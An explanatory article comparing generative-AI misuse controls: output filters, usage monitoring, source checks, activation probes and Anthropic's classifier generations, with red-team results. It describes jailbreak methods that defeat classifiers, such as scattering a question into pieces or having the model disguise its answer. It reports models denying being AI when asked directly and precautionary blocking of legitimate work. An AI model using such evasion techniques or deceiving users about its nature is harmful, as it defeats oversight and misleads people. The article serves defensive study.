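# Controls on misuse of generative AI: monitoring use and verifying sources compared with filtering outputs

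## Where a platform can detect misuse

Misuse of generative AI is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example to write malicious software, clone a stranger's voice or commit fraud. Companies that run generative AI services, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), try to limit misuse with three main kinds of control. An output filter checks a model's output and blocks or alters it. Usage monitoring examines requests, responses and account activity over time. A source check verifies who is making a request, who owns the voice, face or image that a user submits, or where a published item came from.

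A safeguard can base its decisions only on information it receives, and can suppress only events that the system controls. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, states these limits formally. A company can therefore detect misuse only through what it observes between a user's login and the user's later use of the result.

### The path of a request

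A man who asks a chatbot to write a warm reply to someone he met online last week, and uploads a photograph for his dating profile, may be shy or may work for a fraud ring.

A platform can start by examining the user's account. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, suggests using usernames, email addresses and device IDs to ban people who break the rules on child abuse material, and watching for offenders who try to come back. These details link a person's visits but do not establish who the person is.

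People often use a model through another business's app, which forwards their requests through an API (a programming interface), so the company that runs the model sees only the business's account. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI recommends but does not require that these businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request. The identifier is a stable code for one end user, which the business makes by hashing an email address or internal ID (scrambling it one way to hide the original). OpenAI can then block that user without blocking the business's other customers, but a blocked user can return under a new account unless the app prevents this. For visitors who have not logged in, businesses can send a session ID instead, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

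The platform can next check the text of the request. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. A user who asks for a warm reply for a harmful purpose would raise no alarm, because he doesn't need to mention that purpose in the request.

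The company can also compare the photograph with lists of known child sexual abuse images. It can do this with perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint that still matches after someone resizes or compresses the file. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes checking uploads to the company's own products this way. A match is strong evidence that the file is a known abuse image. If an ordinary portrait does not match, the company still does not know whose face it shows or whether that person agreed to its use.

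While the model works on an answer, the company can monitor the model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to sort this activity, rather than text, into categories such as harmful and harmless. The company can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists both among the points where an operator can intervene, but cautions that current methods of either kind can be unreliable.

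The model may also refuse harmful requests itself, because developers train it to. Trained refusal is separate from the three controls because it comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, rather than from an outside system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers and after-the-fact detection as distinct layers. In the company's tests with jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's rules), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that Astra responds more safely when the danger lies in the wider context and the user makes no explicit harmful request. The model still needs access to that context to do this.

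A company can check a model's response before delivering it. OpenAI may hold back the text while it runs extra checks, and if the text fails, the user receives nothing. Anthropic can add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model away from writing spam, for example, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the response entirely. In the dating example, the text being checked would be a polite, affectionate paragraph.

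The provider then logs the exchange, unless the customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store requests and responses after processing. The log can hold the missing context, such as whether the same account has asked for forty warm replies to forty strangers, each with a different life story for the sender. Anthropic uses software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, to catch behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. A log can also expose a split request, in which a user divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, provided that the parts went to the same service and the provider can connect them.

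Finally, the man copies the reply into a messaging app, where the AI company cannot see what happens next. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an operation that the company could see only in part. OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that supported investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI inferred from the scammers' own messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify the losses they mentioned and does not know the total. An operation can also use more than one company's AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

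These controls require the company to run the model on its own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. A host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access and update safeguards, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, it warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain them to remove refusals, and that it could not add protections or withdraw access afterwards. Businesses that run such models can build their own filters and logs, but a fraud ring with its own copy has no reason to. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty controls on models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial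 production. But these controls depend on the operator's cooperation, and Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

### The evidence behind each control

An output filter checks whether a generated text, image or recording would be harmful to provide, and it usually has to do so within moments. Usage monitoring examines records of behaviour, such as repeated requests, linked accounts or a sudden spike in use, and it can do this while the activity is happening or weeks later.

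Source checks use evidence about origin. Some check the requester, to establish who is asking. Trusted access relies on these checks to give vetted users capabilities that a company blocks for everyone else. OpenAI, for example, planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Other source checks cover the material a user uploads. They test whether an image matches a file on a list of illegal images, or whether a person has consented to the use of their voice, face or image.

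After content has left the service and been published, a newspaper or social network can check it for a provenance mark, which is a watermark or signed record that shows where the content was made. Such marks can help them recognise AI-generated content and identify the system behind it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that people can forge or remove them. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the time of GPT-4, distinguishes watermarking from misuse prevention because watermarking can reduce the harm from a fake but doesn't stop someone from making it.

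Filters and monitoring overlap. Google advises developers that they can apply content classifiers to inputs as well as outputs, and an exchange classifier assesses a response together with the request that led to it. Filter results can also inform monitoring. Clifford describes how a user whose requests repeatedly hit an input filter may get a warning, then reduced access or a ban. Monitoring can in turn affect filtering, as when OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. A workable test is whether the same exchange could get a different result because of the account's past activity. If it could, monitoring has contributed to the result; otherwise, the control is acting as a filter, even when it checks the request.

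Government bodies classify these controls differently. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, puts filtering and monitoring under detecting and blocking misuse, and limits on access in a separate category. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes three types. System safeguards stop someone with access from obtaining harmful behaviour from the model, access safeguards keep would-be misusers from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. An output filter is therefore a system safeguard, and an identity check is an access safeguard. Monitoring can be either, depending on whether the company responds by stopping a reply or closing an account.

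### Harmful content and harmful use

Some content is harmful in itself. Working malware that steals passwords is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and its code shows what it does, so a filter has something to recognise. Anthropic runs classifiers to detect attempts to produce it. Some requests for such code are still dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a security team may need a sample of an attack to test its defences.

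Other content becomes harmful only through its use. A romance scammer's message asking how someone's day went is part of a theft, even though a friend could send the same words. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of "romance-baiting", in which scammers build intimacy over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, and senior staff took over to extract money. A model doing the junior work would mostly write small talk and encouragement, and might never process the request for money. Scammers have already tried partial automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a network that posed as a dating agency for young men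 in Indonesia, using both manual prompts and an automated chatbot.

Gressel and colleagues also tested how three filters handle such conversations, running each message through them separately. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, along with tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, but 2.0% of the romance dialogues. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 18.8% of the romance dialogues and Google's Perspective API flagged 1.6%. The researchers judged all the romance flags mistaken, including one for "harassment" on a teasing remark about the other person's awkwardness, and reported a detection rate of zero.

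The dialogues were synthetic, and the OpenAI and Google tools also missed all the tax scams, because they were built to detect toxic speech, not fraud. Llama Guard's results are more informative because the same filter flagged nearly all the tax scams and 75.6% of the e-commerce scams but missed the scam that sounded like friendship. *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, which Potapov wrote for an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, describes the same gap in sextortion, where the model may supply only persuasive language and the coercion happens on another platform.

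### Four measures of accuracy

Comparing controls requires a way to count their mistakes. Take a test set of 100 conversations, 20 of them misuse and 80 legitimate, and a control that flags 24:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the control detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged activity that is misuse, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. The false positive rate matters most to honest users. Precision affects the reviewers who open flagged conversations, because a third of those conversations are innocent here, and that share grows when misuse is rarer. Recall is the hardest to measure in a live service because nobody has a complete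 list of the misuse that the control missed.

Most detectors produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 18 of the 20 harmful conversations but also flag 20 of the 80 legitimate ones. Recall rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 25%, while precision falls to 47%. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful conversation above a random legitimate one. The 20 harmful and 80 legitimate conversations form 1,600 pairs, and if the harmful one scores higher in 1,440 of them, with no ties, the AUC is 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

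Researchers sometimes use these terms differently. Gressel and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 100% for the romance dialogues, meaning that every flag was wrong; in the terms above, precision was zero. None of the three tools flagged more than 0.4% of ordinary chats. The zero precision also depends on what counts as a detection. Every romance dialogue in the test was a scam, so counting by conversation would give OpenAI's tool a recall of 18.8%, although it flagged those conversations for the wrong reason. A human reviewer who followed up the harassment flag might have discovered the scam, whereas an automatic filter would have blocked one joke and let the conversation continue.

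## How output filters work

An output filter scores a reply against a written rule about content and acts on the reply if the score is too high. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic published the first version in February 2025 and one that needs much less computing power in January 2026.

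### From a written policy to a blocked reply

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built the first version. Anthropic started with a policy it calls a constitution, which lists in ordinary language the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

The developers then need examples of both kinds. Anthropic had Claude write a large number of requests and replies for every category in the constitution. To vary them, it translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A contractor also supplied a fixed set of harmless requests, to reduce mistaken blocks. Because Claude writes its examples from the constitution, the company can respond to a new kind of attack by changing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the filter.

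Developers then train a classifier on these examples. Anthropic's classifiers are language models, smaller than the one they guard, trained to give forbidden examples high scores and permitted examples low ones.

Someone must then choose the threshold, the score at which the classifier refuses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's second version, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) usually chose the score at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. With that rate fixed, they could compare classifiers by how many attacks each one missed.

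Finally, the filter has to work while the model is still writing, because otherwise the user would have to wait for the whole reply. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's filter scores the tokens in batches as they appear and stops the reply when the score crosses the threshold. A false alarm cuts off the rest of a harmless reply. When the alarm is correct, the user may already have read the beginning of the reply, unless the service holds back each batch until it has been scored.

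### Filters for images

Image filters also rely on a policy, a classifier and a threshold, but they run at different points. Most image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture over many steps. The early steps show little a classifier could recognise, so a service usually checks the text request before generation and the finished picture afterwards.

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in 2022, is a simple example of the second check. It converts the finished picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this list with stored lists for a set of sexual concepts. If the picture's list is too close to any of them, the user gets a black image.

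Training data is also harder to obtain. A developer can ask a language model for thousands of examples of forbidden text, but cannot lawfully generate child sexual abuse images. Services therefore combine classifiers with matching against known files, though matching catches only copies, not newly generated images.

### The first version and its public test

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the request and the other checked the reply.

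Anthropic first tested a prototype by asking 183 people to break it. The company gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

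The company then tested an improved version on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts got past Claude's own training. With them, 4.4% did, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%, too small a difference to rule out chance in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

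Unlike a fixed list of prompts, people can adapt to the filter. For one week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past the improved version. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations and spent about 3,700 hours in total. The filter held for five days, but over the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

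This test was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live service, it could have investigated the users who kept triggering the classifiers and updated them in response.

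### Why judging a reply alone failed

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the 2025 design, both of which arose because separate classifiers checked the request and the reply, while the harm was clear only from the two together. An attacker could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through one long request, and have the model put them together, so the request classifier checked only the pieces. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer. The request explained how to read the disguised reply, but the reply looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the request.

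These methods give the attacker worse answers, because a model reasons less well when it has to disguise its words. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. The researchers found the difference between the two attacks worrying, since it suggests that an attacker could look for a method that does less damage to the answers.

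The researchers solved this with an exchange classifier, which scores the request by itself and then scores each new part of the reply together with everything before it. A disguised reply is easier to recognise when the classifier checks it alongside the instructions for disguising it, and a question split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting them together. The change needed no new training method, as the researchers applied the existing request classifier to replies as well. But this classifier was larger than the previous reply classifier, so the new system needed about 50% more computing power than the old one.

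To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. Participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round. Language models graded each answer against a list of key information from an unguarded model's answers. The researchers counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

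Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system in 695,000 queries (about 19 per million) and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries (about 9 per million). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the red-teamers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one strategy worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The two systems protected different Claude models, but the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier.

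An exchange classifier still processes only one conversation at a time, so it cannot connect the parts of a request split across separate conversations. It also cannot determine the purpose of a dual-use request.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier uses a little more computing but does not block the user, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their own test data. The larger classifier then clears the harmless exchanges.

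The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges takes about 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second, instead of 100. The first stage then accounts for about 77% of the total. The cascade, newer classifiers and a more efficient pipeline together cut the compute used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

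An attack that the first stage misses does not reach the second. OpenAI's first stage for GPT-5 checks whether a conversation is about biology at all, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

Red-teamers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the reward programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for this system. A reward programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore does not show that none exists.

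### Reading the model's activity with a probe

The first stage could use even less computation by reusing some of what the guarded model has already computed. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. The system normally discards these afterwards, but a probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful.

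The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. As a formula:

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The sigmoid function σ converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05.

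Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to this basic version. In one, they averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that a single odd word could not cause a whole reply to be flagged. In live use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which takes less memory.

In the other change, the researchers gave most weight to errors at the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so if two replies open with the same innocent sentence and only one goes on to discuss weapons, that sentence counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for it. With the new weighting, the probe could give the opening a low score in both cases, while a confident false alarm still carried a heavy penalty.

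Probes take very little computation to run. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers calculated that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many.

The researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The probe missed fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mix using the same data on which they reported the result, which somewhat overstates the combination's performance,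 but a simple equal mix did nearly as well.

### The January 2026 system

In the final design, a first-stage probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. If the probe gives a suspicious score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive one from the probe.

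Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
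| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower computing cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it guarded.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, found one serious vulnerability after 30 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. Red-teamers also spent less than half as many hours on the final system as on the public test in 2025. But in the last two rounds they had more help, because Anthropic gave them practice questions with the grading criteria, and it also offered larger rewards for universal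 attacks.

How far refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of requests with the 2025 version to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design on live traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real requests without blocking them. That figure includes any real attacks the system flagged, so the share of requests wrongly flagged is at most 0.05%.

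Cunningham and colleagues also presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The conference abstract gives the same results as the preprint's abstract, but the conference page lists 27 authors and the preprint lists 29, in a somewhat different order.

The researchers report that when they built these systems, bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier is useless if a fault lets some traffic bypass it or keeps its verdict from taking effect.

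### Long sessions and the Iris Cyber Probe

Google tested probes for its Gemini models in the same month. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also found that probes needed little compute and were useful against misuse, but were unreliable when real traffic differed from the training data. For example, probes trained on short conversations did badly on long ones. Even so, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

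Long inputs matter most when a model works as an agent, running commands and using tools over hundreds of steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, built at Reflection AI to detect when the company's model Beam helps with cyberattacks in such sessions. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a small running memory from token to token, so each score reflects earlier parts of the session as well as the current token.

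The researchers also changed the labels. They split each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label every chunk as harmful or harmless. A probe trained on these labels can learn to flag a user's harmful request without flagging the model's refusal. The training data contained more than a million labelled chunks from real use, outside suppliers and an automated attacker they had built.

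The probe was compared with a text monitor, the language model Kimi K3, which read each chunk along with the text before it. Both were set to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. When the limit was lowered to 1% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%.

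The probe's advantage was mostly in locating the harm within a session. When the task was only to tell whether a session contained any misuse, the probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, at the 5% setting. That advantage matters for a filter, which has to interrupt at the right moment, but much less for a system that sends whole sessions to a human reviewer. However, in 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised its first alert after the first harmful chunk, and in another 168 it raised none.

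Part of the probe's lead may come from the labels, because the same process labelled both the training data and the test data. The probe had learned from about a million examples of how the labeller applied the policy, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt describing the policy. The labels also contain errors. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 10.8% of the chunks labelled harmless, mostly in sessions that also contained misuse. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from those sessions, many appeared to be harmful.

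Results on other data were mixed:

- In 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, the probe raised a false alarm in 0.56%, at the 5% setting.
- On single requests about cyberattacks, without a long session around them, text monitors did better when false alarms had to be rare. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% but wrongly flagged only 0.13%.
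- The researchers replayed recorded attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, 8.27% of which had succeeded against Beam. The probe would have left 0.56% both successful and unflagged. The attacker had not been able to adapt to the probe, however, and for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks at least one successful attack still went unnoticed.

The probe also slows the system more than the small amount of computation it adds would suggest. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but required extra hardware. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company that replaces its model must train a new probe, whereas it can keep using the same text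 classifier.

### Changing a filter in service

Developers keep changing filters after release because attackers find gaps and users complain about refusals. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The technique had been serious enough to prompt US export controls. The figure applies only to that technique, and a new one could still get through.

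A month later Anthropic loosened the same model's biology filter to reduce false positives. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut the number of blocks by about 85%, but that the filter still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The January system's low flag rate therefore did not solve the problem of mistaken refusals for later models. A company can change the policy, the classifier or the threshold with each release, and any of these changes can alter the error rates.

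Anthropic has also begun to use the guarded model itself as a classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short instruction to assess the conversation after each of Claude's replies. Claude then classifies whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to generate only a few more tokens. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it is more useful for monitoring use than for filtering outputs.

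With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier rather than strict recall, and they exclude misuse that both methods miss. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

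## What the content of an output cannot show

Better classifiers recognise harmful content more reliably, but some misuse leaves nothing in the content to recognise. The argument has three premises:

1. An output filter bases its decision on content, meaning the reply and sometimes the request that led to it.
2. Some content is harmful or harmless depending on facts outside it, such as the user's purpose, their authority to act, or who will receive the result.
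3. People for whom those facts differ can send the same request and get the same reply.

A filter will therefore sometimes treat two people alike when only one of them should get the reply. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems lack the real-world context of dual-use requests, so they sometimes make arbitrary choices, refusing legitimate users and helping harmful ones.

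Suppose 100 people send an identical request and three of them mean harm. A filter can allow the request and miss three cases of misuse, or block it and turn away 97 honest users. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the requests are identical. A user can add an explanation, such as "my client has authorised this", but someone with no client can falsely make the same claim.

The argument does not establish how common such requests are. That depends on the kind of misuse.

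### A penetration test, a product review and a dating message

In a penetration test, a company hires someone to attack its computer systems and report the weaknesses. The tester may ask a model for code that exploits a flaw in the company's server, and a criminal may ask for the same code. A filter can identify what the code does, but not whether the server's owner agreed to the attack. Evidence of the agreement exists outside the code, for example in a contract, so AI companies can vet security professionals.

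The text of a product review does not show whether the review is true. A customer who writes poor English might ask for three sentences saying that a kettle boils quickly and its lid still fits after six months. The seller might ask for the same three sentences to post under an invented name. A filter cannot determine whether the person asking bought the kettle. But a single request for fifty reviews, written as if by fifty different customers, is suspicious in itself, and a filter could reasonably block it.

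The dating message is even harder to judge, because whether it is harmful depends on what the sender intends to do weeks later. The request can look as innocent as the message. Gressel and colleagues point out that a scammer may only need to ask the model to befriend someone. They also tested whether models admit to being AI, a safeguard that does not require anyone to judge the sender's purpose. Models from every major vendor failed, posing as humans and denying that they were AI even when asked directly. Reliable disclosure would protect people chatting with an automated account, but a scammer who copies messages across by hand could leave out the admission.

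Developers can give a filter more content to check. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of the user. An uploaded spreadsheet of lonely strangers and their savings would make the dating message look suspicious, but a careful scammer would not upload one. Anthropic is also starting to use "account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks, which adds usage monitoring to the filter.

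### How Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests

After Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block. It has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block for now |
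| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how existing malware works | Allow |

The categories sort activities by who usually benefits from them. Prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for avoiding detection. In the high-risk category, the company says that context separates legitimate from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It therefore accepts that it cannot judge these requests by their content alone, and it blocks them for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users.

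The harm in a reply can also depend on when the model gives it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model tricked into finding the flaw at that time would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same reply today would give them nothing new, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The example's rating on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity therefore falls to zero.

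These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so the fake review and the dating message are outside the four categories. Anthropic says separate classifiers handle some of the excluded topics.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

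Widening the margin, like lowering a classifier's threshold, raises both recall and the false positive rate. For example, among 1,000 legitimate cybersecurity requests and 50 harmful ones, a wider margin might stop eight more harmful requests but also block 150 more legitimate ones, or about 19 for each additional harmful request stopped. No margin, however wide, can separate a penetration tester from a criminal who sends the same words, because both requests get the same score.

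The margin also gives the company some protection against jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic says this happened with the jailbreak that led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in calling the incident minor, but it also tested the claim. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added to block the technique flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

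A mistaken block harms the user less if they still get an answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the service passes it to a less capable Claude model, so a programmer blocked by mistake usually gets some help.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of this drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks cannot show this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

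Fable has blocked penetration testing and exploit writing throughout these changes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for it. Anthropic can therefore refuse one customer's request and fulfil an identical request from another, but only because it has checked who the second customer is.

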